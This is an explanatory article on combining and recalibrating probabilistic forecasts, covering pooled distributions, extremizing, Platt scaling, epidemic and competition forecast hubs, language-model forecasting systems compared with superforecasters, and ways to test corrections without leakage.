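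When calibrated forecasts are pooled with equal weights, too few outcomes fall in the tails of the pool unless the members always agree. This follows from the level at which an outcome falls in each distribution, which is also the quantity used in quantile recalibration. The pool's level is the average of the members' levels, so an outcome at level 0.2 for one member and 0.6 for the other is at level 0.4 in their pool. A calibrated member's levels spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. Averaging levels that differ gives a smaller variance, so the pool's levels bunch in the middle.

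No choice of positive weights avoids this. Quantile averaging reduces the problem, but Krüger proves that, under mild conditions, it also fails to produce a fully calibrated forecast from fully calibrated members.

### The beta-transformed pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to recalibrate after combining. Their beta-transformed pool passes the pool's cumulative probabilities through a curve with two coefficients,

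G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + w₂F₂(y) + …),

where *B* is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both are 1, the curve is a straight line and the pool stays as it was. Equal values above 1 narrow the distribution, and unequal values also shift it. With α = β = 2, the new 0.9 quantile is the pool's old 0.80 quantile. For the two weather models, the 80% interval shrinks from −0.85 to 2.85 to −0.30 to 2.30, almost the same as with quantile averaging. The difference is that the forecaster learns the amount of narrowing from past outcomes, so the curve can also widen a pool of overconfident members.

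A simpler correction, the spread-adjusted pool, multiplies every member's spread around its own median by a common factor *c* before pooling. It can't remove the variance that comes from the distance between the members. In the example, even a *c* close to zero would leave a pooled distribution with two narrow peaks and a standard deviation of 1 °C.

Gneiting and Ranjan compared the methods in three tests. The first was a simulation in which three forecasters shared some information and each also had some of their own. The second used two-day-ahead forecasts of maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport from eight runs of a regional weather model, each with different starting data. They fitted the combinations on 500 days and tested them on the next 559. The third combined a GARCH model and a simple moving-average model of daily S&P 500 returns, with more than 4,000 days each for fitting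 and testing. The table gives average log scores on the test data, where higher is better.

| Forecast | Simulation | Seattle temperature | S&P 500 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | −1.992 | −2.041 | 3.458 |
| Linear pool | −1.922 | −2.010 | 3.469 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | −1.892 | −1.961 | 3.470 |
| Beta-transformed pool | −1.886 | −1.960 | 3.470 |

Narrowing the linear pool with a beta transformation raised the density at a typical Seattle outcome by about 5%, more than the 3% gained by moving from the best single forecast to the linear pool. The linear pool gave three of the eight runs almost no weight, while the beta-transformed pool gave two of those three about 8% each. Each additional member widens a linear pool, so the fit probably dropped useful runs to keep the distribution narrow. Neither method gave the third run any weight. It came from the same American weather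 centre as one of the most heavily weighted runs and added little to it.

For share returns, the correction barely helped, because the GARCH model had about four-fifths of the weight and the pool was only slightly too wide. A single model that described both the average return and its volatility scored 3.473, better than any combination of the two separate models. When a forecaster can merge the information itself, doing so is better than merging finished distributions. In the A and B example, someone who knew both amounts could forecast A + B with an error variance of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the midpoint.

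Despite these results, the beta-transformed pool remains less common in practice than the linear pool, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

### Correcting the members or the combination

The theorem implies that recalibrating the members before combining them can't replace a correction afterwards, because a pool of calibrated members that disagree is always too wide. If the members are overconfident, recalibrating them first may even make the pool worse, because their narrowness would have offset the width that pooling adds. In the earlier table, raising the members' stated variance from 0.50 to the correct 1.00 takes the pool's variance from exactly right to 67% too large.

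The Seattle forecasts show the size of the effect. Gneiting and Ranjan first turned each run into an approximately calibrated normal distribution, with standard deviations between 1.96 and 2.21 °C. Pooling these gave the log score of −2.010, and applying the beta transformation afterwards raised it to −1.960. They also tried Bayesian model averaging, which estimates the weights and one common spread together to fit the combined distribution. The estimated standard deviation was 1.57 °C, too narrow for any run on its own, and the combination scored −1.963. Both methods fitted the final distribution to the outcomes, the beta transformation by adjusting the pooled distribution and Bayesian model averaging by adjusting the components and their weights.

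Correcting the members first still makes sense when their faults differ. If one model is always 3 °C too warm, it adds a misplaced hump to the pool, and a curve applied afterwards can't separate the hump from real information. Gneiting and Ranjan expect a benefit from adjusting members first when their spreads are wrong by very different amounts, or all wrong in the same direction, and say that unpublished simulations partly support this. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) first corrects weather forecasts with EMOS, then fits a beta-transformed pool by minimising the CRPS over the same training period.

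Each step needs data to estimate its parameters. For eight members, the Seattle procedure estimated 24 coefficients for the normal distributions, then seven free weights and two coefficients for the curve, which is feasible with 500 days of data. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that with a few dozen outcomes, the plain linear pool may be the best choice despite its known fault. A reasonable default is to remove clear biases from the members, combine them, and use the rest of the calibration sample to adjust the width of the result.

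### Means and medians in the COVID-19 hub

Teams submitted quantiles to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, so its organisers combined quantiles rather than probabilities. They used the equally weighted mean at each quantile level until July 2020 and then switched to the median.

The case for the median is partly theoretical. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that taking the median of cumulative probabilities gives better calibration than the linear pool when experts are independent and well calibrated, and that under certain conditions it equals the median of the quantiles. For the hub, robustness mattered more. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, Evan Ray and colleagues concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice because some submissions were occasionally far out of line with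 the reported data and the teams' relative accuracy kept changing. Weights trained on past scores could help where some teams had a stable record of good forecasts.

Krüger's theory fits this finding. Equal weights are optimal for the linear pool if all members have the same expected score and the two members of every pair differ by the same expected amount. He considers equal performance a plausible starting assumption when teams enter and leave, as they do in epidemic forecasting.

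Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021 and found that the hub's combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Only about two-thirds of the 27 individual models with regular submissions beat a naive baseline.

Velma Lopez and colleagues examined about 9.7 million forecasts of state-level COVID-19 cases from August 2020 to December 2021. Combinations again did better than other approaches, but forecasts were generally worst when cases were rising or falling fast. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

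Combining can do little about such failures, because the members tend to make the same mistake. If every model expects cases to level off and they double instead, the median forecast is as wrong as a typical member. A linear pool would not help much either, since its extra width comes from disagreement between members, and in this case they largely agree. Trained weights can make the forecast worse near a peak, because the teams that scored best during the rise may be the ones that extrapolate growth most strongly.

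### Influenza after the pandemic

The American influenza hub, FluSight, now asks for forecasts of weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Sarah Mathis and colleagues evaluated the forecasts from two seasons. In 2021–22, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline, and the hub's combined forecast ranked second. In 2022–23, 12 of 18 models beat the baseline, and the combined forecast ranked fifth.

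The combination was never the best forecast, but nobody could have known beforehand which model would be. Its ranking was more impressive in the first season, when most of the models would have been worse than a naive forecast. Its accuracy and coverage declined at longer horizons, and it too had difficulty when admissions changed quickly.

### Combined intervals in M4

In *Combining prediction intervals in the M4 competition*, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Victor Richmond Jose tested six simple combination rules on far more series, but only for one pair of quantiles, the limits of the 95% interval. They applied the rules to the 20 valid sets of submitted intervals. The submitted intervals were mostly miscalibrated, and combining them improved both calibration and accuracy. Averaging the limits worked quite well. The median was more robust, as was a trimmed average that discards the innermost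 limits, which widens the interval.

Averaging the limits of several prediction intervals gives an interval whose width is the average of their widths. If two intervals run from 180 to 210 and from 200 to 230, their average runs from 190 to 220 and is still 30 units wide. Any improvement in coverage must therefore come from better placement, or from wide intervals making up for narrow ones. This is why a rule that also adds width is useful when most members are overconfident.

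Petropoulos and Svetunkov combined four standard methods in their M4 entry, using the median for both point forecasts and prediction intervals, and ranked sixth in both. A forecaster can therefore get competitive intervals this way without training a model across series.

### The M6 crowd

Averaging probabilities had its most striking success in the M6 competition, where most teams did worse than a uniform forecast, which gives each fifth a probability of 0.2 and scores 0.16. Only 38 of the 163 teams that competed from the start beat it, and only three did so in all twelve rounds. The teams' average score was 0.179, 12% worse than the uniform forecast.

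Makridakis and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the uniform one. The average beat the uniform forecast, and therefore at least three-quarters of the teams. Krüger's identity applies to this score, so disagreement among the teams must have improved the average's score by about 0.02. Without that improvement, the average would have scored clearly worse than the uniform forecast.

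Overconfidence explains much of this. Even for the 38 better teams, events given probabilities above 0.3 happened less often than forecast, and the gap grew as the probabilities rose. Averaging overconfident forecasts that disagree pulls the probabilities back towards 0.2. Part of the crowd's advantage over the typical team therefore came from this moderation, which a team could have achieved by shrinking its own forecasts towards 0.2. But moderation alone can at best match the uniform forecast, so to beat it the average must have kept some information about which assets would rank where.

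Makridakis and colleagues also averaged the forecasts of the best 5%, 10% and 15% of teams. Each of these averages was more accurate than the best single team, which beat the uniform forecast by only about 2%. But they chose the groups by final score, which no one could have known during the competition. Only the average of all 138 teams could have been computed without those scores, and the evidence for its success comes from a single year.

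## Combining and recalibrating probabilities of events

In M6, averaging helped partly because it moderated overconfident probabilities. Forecasts of yes-or-no events are often underconfident instead. When several people each know something different, the average of their probabilities tends to be too close to 50%, and moving it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, can improve it.

### Why the average is too cautious

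Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and two forecasters each have a piece of evidence that the other lacks. Either piece alone raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The average of the two forecasts is 70%, but if the pieces are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and arrive at 84.5%.

Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem that a pool of calibrated forecasts isn't sharp enough also holds for yes-or-no events. Satopää and Ungar (2015) add in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts doesn't correspond to any set of information about the event, even if each forecast does.

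*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes another cause, which operates even when everyone has the same evidence. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end tend to pull the average towards the middle. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and three forecasters answer 81%, 95% and 98.8%. The lowest and highest answers are equally far from 95% in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), but the mean of the three probabilities is 92%. The median and the probability corresponding to the average log-odds are both 95%.

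### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a combined probability *p* away from 50%:

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With *a* = 1, the probability stays the same. With *a* = 2, a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.845, which is the correct combined probability for the two forecasters with independent evidence.

Extremizing a forecast of 0.70 lowers the expected Brier score from 0.150 to 0.128 if such events happen 85% of the time, but raises it from 0.210 to 0.231 if they happen 70% of the time. The original and extremized forecasts have the same expected score if the events happen 77% of the time, which is midway between the two forecasts.

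The right *a* depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both had read the same article and knew nothing else, the correct combined forecast would still be 70%, so *a* should be 1. In general, suppose *N* forecasters have equally strong evidence, measured in log-odds. If a share *s* of each one's evidence is common to all and the rest is private and independent, then

a = s + N(1 − s).

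For two forecasters who share half of their evidence, *a* is 1.5 and the combined forecast is 78%. Ten forecasters who share 90% of their evidence need an *a* of 1.9, compared with 10 if they shared none. A team that has discussed a question should therefore need less extremizing than the same people working alone.

The formula also assumes a base rate of 50%. Satopää and Ungar define extremizing as moving the forecast away from the long-run average, which may not be 50%. Suppose an event normally happens 10% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%. Each forecaster's evidence raises the probability, so someone with both pieces of evidence would say 62%, but the formula with *a* = 2 lowers the forecast to 16%.

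### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, the two-coefficient curve that can relabel quantiles, also works on event probabilities. It multiplies the log-odds by a slope *a* and adds an intercept *b*, which allows for a base rate other than 50%. Extremizing is the special case with *b* = 0. In the example with a 10% base rate, the correct line has *a* = 2 and *b* = 2.2. The forecaster fits both coefficients to past forecasts and outcomes, usually by maximising the average log score.

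The fitted slope can also be below 1. If events forecast at 70% happen only 60% of the time, a slope of 0.48 with no intercept corrects the forecasts. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this anti-extremizing and questions the habit of making every average more extreme. The clearest reason to anti-extremize is that the individual forecasts are overconfident, since averaging may not moderate them enough.

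*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that extremizing requires someone to choose an extra parameter. A value that performs best on one set of questions may do so partly by chance, as with any correction fitted to a small calibration sample.

### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the early evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the IARPA tournament. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Ville Satopää and five colleagues used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. They averaged the forecasters' log-odds and multiplied the average by a slope estimated by logistic regression. This method did better than several widely used ways of combining forecasts. In another paper, Satopää (2014) cites a study of international events in which extremizing also improved simple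 averages.

Extremizing's contribution cannot be measured from the team's success in the tournament alone, because Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues name five causes: finding talented people, training them in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, grouping the best in elite teams, and combining the forecasts with new algorithms. Some of these also change how much extremizing is best. Team members share evidence, which lowers the best slope, and training may make individual forecasters more or less confident.

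A later test on superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in such tournaments, suggests a small gain. In 2024 a panel of them answered 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and data series such as share prices. The median of about eight answers per question had a Brier score of 0.111. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that a slope of 1.72 suited these medians best. Its comparison implies that the Brier score after scaling was still above 0.1076, so the gain was at most about 3%, even with the slope chosen in hindsight.

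### Averaging repeated runs of a language model

Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater built a forecasting system that uses all these steps. Ten copies of a language model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten and searches for facts that could settle them. Platt scaling then adjusts the result. The table shows Brier scores for different versions of the system on the same 498 questions.

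| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor with further searches | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, Platt scaling with a preset slope | 0.1076 |
| Mean of ten, Platt scaling fitted on other questions | 0.1104 |
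| Mean of ten, isotonic regression fitted on other questions | 0.1134 |

Averaging ten runs lowered the score by 3.6%. For squared errors, the gain from averaging equals the average squared distance of the runs from their mean, so a typical run was 6 or 7 percentage points from the mean. As with other averages of similar forecasts, five runs should give 80% of the possible gain and ten should give 90%. This agrees with Alur and colleagues, who saw a small further improvement beyond five runs.

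Asking a model to judge the ten forecasts was worse than taking their mean. Alur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor did better because it gathered new evidence, and because its forecast replaced the mean only when it had high confidence in the change. But its gain over the mean was only 0.0015, slightly less than the difference between the paper's two figures for a single run, 0.1182 and 0.1199. The complete system and the scaled mean have the same published score, 0.1076, so it is hard to tell what the supervisor adds once the probabilities have been scaled.

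### Correcting a model that hedges

Repeated runs of one model share most of their evidence, so the argument from separate information gives little reason to extremize their average. Alur and colleagues had a different reason to extremize. Language models hedge, and may give a probability of 60% where the evidence supports 85%. They think this hedging probably comes from training on human ratings of answers, and they found that changing the prompt did little to prevent it.

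They used no intercept and a slope of √3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed on theoretical grounds in 2022. This slope turns 0.70 into 0.81 and 0.60 into 0.67, so it only partly corrects the hedging in the example. It still lowered the Brier score by 5.6%, more than averaging did. Forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8 improved most. Forecasts near 0 or 1 have little room to improve, and a forecast on the wrong side of 50% gets worse.

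When the correction was learned from a different set of questions, Platt scaling kept just over half of its gain, and isotonic regression, which is more flexible, kept almost none. The best slope in hindsight was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for the superforecasters, so a slope learned from one group of forecasters may be wrong for another.

Scaling also improved forecasts in other tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports on bots, automated forecasters that usually run on language models. Platt scaling lowered the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two quarterly tournaments, and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The gain on yes-or-no questions is two and a half times the gain in the Bridgewater test, perhaps because the bots varied more in quality.

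Scaling can also change which forecaster appears more accurate. In one study in the review, a language-model system had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. Platt scaling lowered the system's score to 0.0934, but nobody scaled the crowd's forecasts. A fair comparison would scale both or neither. An informal check on different questions also failed to reproduce the system's result.

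A survey of bot makers in autumn 2025 seems to count against extremizing. Among the prize winners, those whose bots capped their probabilities at a minimum and a maximum tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.48. Capped bots may have been better in other respects too, but a cap makes sense because Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. A slope of √3 moves 0.97 to 0.998. If the event then doesn't happen, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.94 to 0.995, but the logarithmic penalty rises from 3.5 to 6.0. A bot maker could still extremize moderate probabilities and cap the result, and the cap would be especially useful if the bot occasionally misreads a question.

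### Adding the market price

Prediction markets offer contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a probability. Alur and colleagues combined such prices with their system's forecasts on 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, each asked at five dates. The market alone had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system 0.126. A weighted average, with weights of 0.67 on the market and 0.33 on the system, scored 0.106.

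Adding the less accurate forecast still improved on the better one by about 4%. The scores imply that the two typically differed by about 20 percentage points, which leaves a lot of room for averaging to help. The weights came from the same questions, with one forecast left out at a time. This could slightly overstate the gain, although a single free weight can't overfit much with 1,610 forecasts.

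On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from markets, combining the system's forecast with the market price did not help. The system scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 after a weighted average with the price. Its prompt already included the price, which had improved its score from 0.085. Averaging in the price again could only introduce error in the weight, and that error is considerable with 76 questions. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.42 to 1.

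A model that is shown the market price may still forecast worse than the price itself. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, compared the benchmark's own baseline models with and without the market price in the prompt. On an index where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecast worse.

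Dominus also tested 527 entries, including outside submissions and human panels. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. Still, 75% of the leaderboard entries scored no better than a copy of the older price. A forecaster who has a market price should therefore use it as the benchmark, and test a weighted average against it before letting a model revise it freely.

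### The latest standing against expert forecasters

Metaculus has compared teams of bots with teams of professional forecasters on questions whose outcomes nobody yet knew. The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
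| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the latest difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The professionals kept a small lead as individuals, and four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine of ten in spring.

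Part of the bot team's strength comes from combining forecasts. In Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did no better, and those with 30 or more bots did clearly worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking their median, which can't protect a team if most of its members are weak. Metaculus chose the team members by their scores on other questions, so a real user with a similar record of scores could have picked them too.

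Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it gives a final forecast. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

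The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare answers to different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that constantly improving systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus results also show near-parity, and they avoid this problem because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

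### When recalibration makes decisions worse

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee that every user of a forecast benefits. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) develops a measure, the informativeness gap (InfoGap), to find the user who loses most.

A trader can buy or sell, at a price *t*, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. The trader buys if the forecast is above *t* and sells otherwise. The difference in average profit between using one set of forecasts and using another depends on the price. InfoGap is the largest advantage that the first set has over the second at any price from 0 to 1. Feng and colleagues prove that no other decision about the event gives the first set a larger advantage, as long as the event changes the payoff of any action by at most 1.

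Suppose recalibration with *a* = 2 raises a forecast from 0.60 to 0.69, but such events happen 60% of the time. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens is priced at 65 cents, a trader using the original forecast would sell and make an average profit of 5 cents, while a trader using the recalibrated forecast would buy and lose an average of 5 cents. At a price of 30 or 80 cents, recalibration wouldn't change the trade, because both forecasts are on the same side of the price.

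The difference in profit, averaged over all prices from 0 to 1, equals the difference in Brier score. The Brier score therefore applies to a user who could face any price in that range, while InfoGap applies to the worst price for that particular comparison. A correction can improve the Brier score and still do badly on InfoGap.

Feng and colleagues collected probabilities from four inexpensive language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The models used five weather readings to forecast two rain events, and recent prices and news to forecast eight events about rises in the price of Bitcoin. For each of the 40 combinations of model and event, the researchers fitted six recalibration methods on a random 45% of the data. They used the rest to measure how much a user could lose by switching from the original forecasts to the recalibrated ones.

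Temperature scaling did worst. In nearly half of the 40 cases, it left some user worse off by more than 0.05, or 5 cents per contract in the trading example. Histogram binning, which replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, did so in about 30% of cases. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a Bayesian version of binning were in between. The most reliable method was scaling-binning, which fits a smooth curve, then gives each group of similar forecasts the curve's average value in that group.

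For a yes-or-no event, temperature scaling is the same as the extremizing formula with *a* = 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature. It cannot move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. If a model gives a probability of 60% to events that happen 30% of the time, temperature scaling can only lower the forecast towards 50%. Large errors of this kind are likely in these data, where Qwen-Plus's probabilities for rain on a single day differed from the observed frequencies by 36 percentage points on average. Platt scaling has an intercept, so it can move a forecast across 50%. Scaling-binning probably beats histogram binning because averaging a fitted curve is less noisy than counting outcomes in a small group.

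These results don't show that recalibration made the forecasts less valuable on average. InfoGap measures the harm at the worst price and leaves out gains at the others. Because that price is chosen using the test outcomes, InfoGap tends to show some harm even where there is none. Each Bitcoin event had only about 200 test days, so chance alone could produce a gap of a few hundredths. The eight Bitcoin events also share the same days, so the 40 cases are less independent than they look.

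Feng and colleagues also tried fitting the correction with a penalty on InfoGap, to account for the worst-off user as well as the average log score. This reduced the harm most for temperature scaling, and less for Platt scaling and scaling-binning. They let the penalty's strength vary between events, which may overstate the benefit. A user who always acts at the same threshold can more simply compare the original and recalibrated forecasts at that threshold alone.

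## Testing a correction before using it

A correction nearly always improves the forecasts used to fit it. A rolling-origin test can show whether it would have improved new forecasts, provided that the forecaster fits and chooses the correction using only what was known at each date.

### A test in five steps

Suppose the shop has six years of monthly sales and wants to compare several corrections for forecasts one month ahead.

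1. Set aside the last 12 months and leave them untouched until step 5.
2. From the end of year two, fit the base model each month to the sales known by then, and forecast the next month. This gives 36 errors by the end of year five.
3. From the end of year three, fit every candidate correction each month to the errors known by then, and apply it to the next forecast. This gives 24 corrected forecasts per candidate.
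4. Compare the candidates on those 24 months, with the mean correction and no correction among them, and choose one.
5. Run the chosen correction through the last 12 months, still refitting it monthly, and compare it with the mean correction and no correction.

If the manager dislikes the result and tries another candidate on the same 12 months, the manager is now using those months to choose a correction, so the shop needs a new test period. If the shop plans to choose again every year, the test should also repeat step 4 at each past year-end.

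Comparing a complex correction with the mean correction shows how much the extra complexity helps. If a neural network lowers the error by 6% and the mean correction lowers it by 5%, the network adds only about 1%. Twelve months of data from one series can't confirm such a small difference, so a firm should pool results from many products.

Every choice made from the data has to follow the same rule, including the choice of predictors. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, demonstrates this with 80 cases and 120 predictors of pure noise. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random event above a random non-event, which is 0.50 for guessing. Selecting the predictors once, on all the training data, gave a cross-validation score of 0.77, while repeating the selection inside each training portion gave 0.42.

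### How later outcomes leak in

When forecasts are for several months ahead, the most recent ones don't have outcomes yet. Suppose the shop's monthly changes in sales are independent and unpredictable, so the best forecast for any future month is the latest month's sales. The error of a three-month-ahead forecast is then the sum of three monthly changes. The shop wants to correct the forecast it issues at the end of May.

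| Issued at the end of | Forecast for | Changes that make up the error | Error known at the end of May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | May | March, April, May | Yes |
| March | June | April, May, June | No |
| April | July | May, June, July | No |
| May | August | June, July, August | No (the forecast to correct) |

The latest known error is from the February forecast. It shares no month with the new error, so adding it to the new forecast would double the mean squared error. Someone testing the correction carelessly might treat every earlier forecast's error as known and add the April forecast's error instead. That error shares June and July with the new one, so the mean squared error would appear to fall by a third. Multiplying the April error by 2/3 first would raise the apparent gain to 44%, but none of this gain would exist in real use.

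For a horizon of *h* steps, the forecaster must therefore drop the latest *h* − 1 forecasts from each calibration sample, including the one used at the start of the final test period. Gogas's software has a setting for this but doesn't apply it automatically. Overlapping errors also make results look more significant than they are, unless the significance test allows for the overlap. In the example, the usual standard error of the average error would be too small by a factor of 1.7.

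Leaks can also occur before anyone fits a correction. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before dividing it into training and test periods. They also describe a day-ahead model that uses summary figures for the whole of the current day. It can't be run until midnight, so staff who work from nine to five get the forecast on the day it covers. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) examines a similar mistake, cutting a series into overlapping input and output sequences before dividing it. If agencies revise their figures, the test should use the figures as first published, a point that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes about historical data in general.

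If the base forecast comes from a pretrained model, test data may have leaked into the pretraining. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compared two versions of Moirai, one of which had 0.1% of the test data in its pretraining set. At long horizons, that version's average percentage error was 29 points lower than the clean version's. Their pretraining data also differed in other ways, so the leak may not explain the whole gap.

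### What M5 shows about choosing

In M5, 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the best benchmark with the forecasts they chose for the final ranking. If every team had chosen its best submission, 672 would have beaten it.

The second figure benefits from hindsight. If a team makes ten submissions that each have an independent 10% chance of beating the benchmark, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, but the team can't know in advance which one. The effect in M5 was smaller, because a team's submissions resemble each other and most teams made only one.

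Still, 257 of those 672 teams had a submission that beat the benchmark but ended up with one that didn't. Makridakis and colleagues think misleading validation scores were probably the cause. But some of these teams may not have selected a final submission at all. When a team selected nothing, the system took the team's most accurate submission from the 28-day validation period, and 2,939 teams submitted nothing after that period ended. Better validation of the forecasts they already had could therefore have helped at most these 257 teams beat the benchmark. The top four teams and most of the top 50 validated their methods on at least four 28-day periods.

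Gogas measured the same gap on 59 monthly M4 series, with test periods of about five years. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the best of ten models beat a naive benchmark on 68% of the series, but the model chosen beforehand from the training data beat it on only 36%. For forecasts one month ahead, the figures were 78% and 69%.

Bojer and Meldgaard, however, saw little overfitting to held-out data in six earlier competitions on Kaggle, the platform that hosted M5, even though teams used the same data repeatedly to choose inputs and settings. They suggest that the public leaderboard acted as a second validation period. A team whose forecasts improved on its own held-out data but got worse on the leaderboard could tell something was wrong. A company can copy this by keeping two validation periods before the final one. But Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed only top-25 solutions, and teams that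 overfitted badly would rarely have ranked that high.

### When an average gain hides widespread losses

Suppose a firm tests two corrections on ten products. The table gives invented mean absolute errors in units.

| Product | No correction | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| 6 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
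| 7 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| 8 | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| 9 | 30 | 20 | 38 |
| 10 | 40 | 22 | 50 |
| Mean error | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Share of products improved | – | 20% | 80% |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Correction A lowers the mean error by 10% but makes eight of the ten forecasts worse. Correction B improves eight forecasts and has the best average rank, but raises the mean error by 5%. Both look slightly better than no correction on the geometric mean of the ratios.

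A rank test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. A few extreme errors don't distort it, but it treats a gain of one unit the same as a gain of 18. Ten products are also too few for a firm conclusion. If a correction had no real effect and each product's forecasts were equally likely to improve or get worse, at least eight of the ten would still change in the same direction 11% of the time.

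A head office that pays for every unit of error would prefer A, but if ten managers each planned one product, most would prefer B. The firm would do best to apply A only to products 9 and 10, but picking them from this table would again be using hindsight. Rules for withholding a correction are meant to identify such products in advance.

The same disagreement appeared in M5. Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams and the benchmark on every series and averaged the ranks. The competition's winner came 13th on this measure, and the runner-up came 47th among the teams and behind the benchmark, although its score was 21.3% better than the benchmark's. The score gave more weight to products with high dollar sales and weighted all twelve aggregation levels equally, while the average rank counted every series equally. On average, the top 50 teams beat the benchmark by 40% on total sales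 but by only 3% at the three product levels. In M4, by contrast, the five most accurate methods were also among the top five by average rank.

Reporting both kinds of measure makes such conflicts visible. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, give each model a skill score and a win rate, which is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. The win rate does not reflect the size of the differences, and it changes whenever someone adds a model. The paper also resamples the tasks 1,000 times to see whether an advantage depends on a few tasks. If the firm resampled its ten products this way, 11% of the samples would contain neither product 9 nor product 10, and correction A would raise the error in all of those.

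An average over horizons can hide losses in the same way. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) compares two economic models and finds that the more flexible model was more accurate up to seven quarters ahead for output growth and up to five for the US policy interest rate. The confidence bands were wide in every case. A firm should therefore check a correction separately at each horizon it uses, but expect the results to be noisy.

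### Single windows and many attempts

A correction can do well in a single test period by chance. M5's final period ran from 23 May to 19 June 2016 and included Memorial Day, the NBA finals and part of Ramadan. A multiplier that worked in those four weeks might not work in the four weeks before Christmas.

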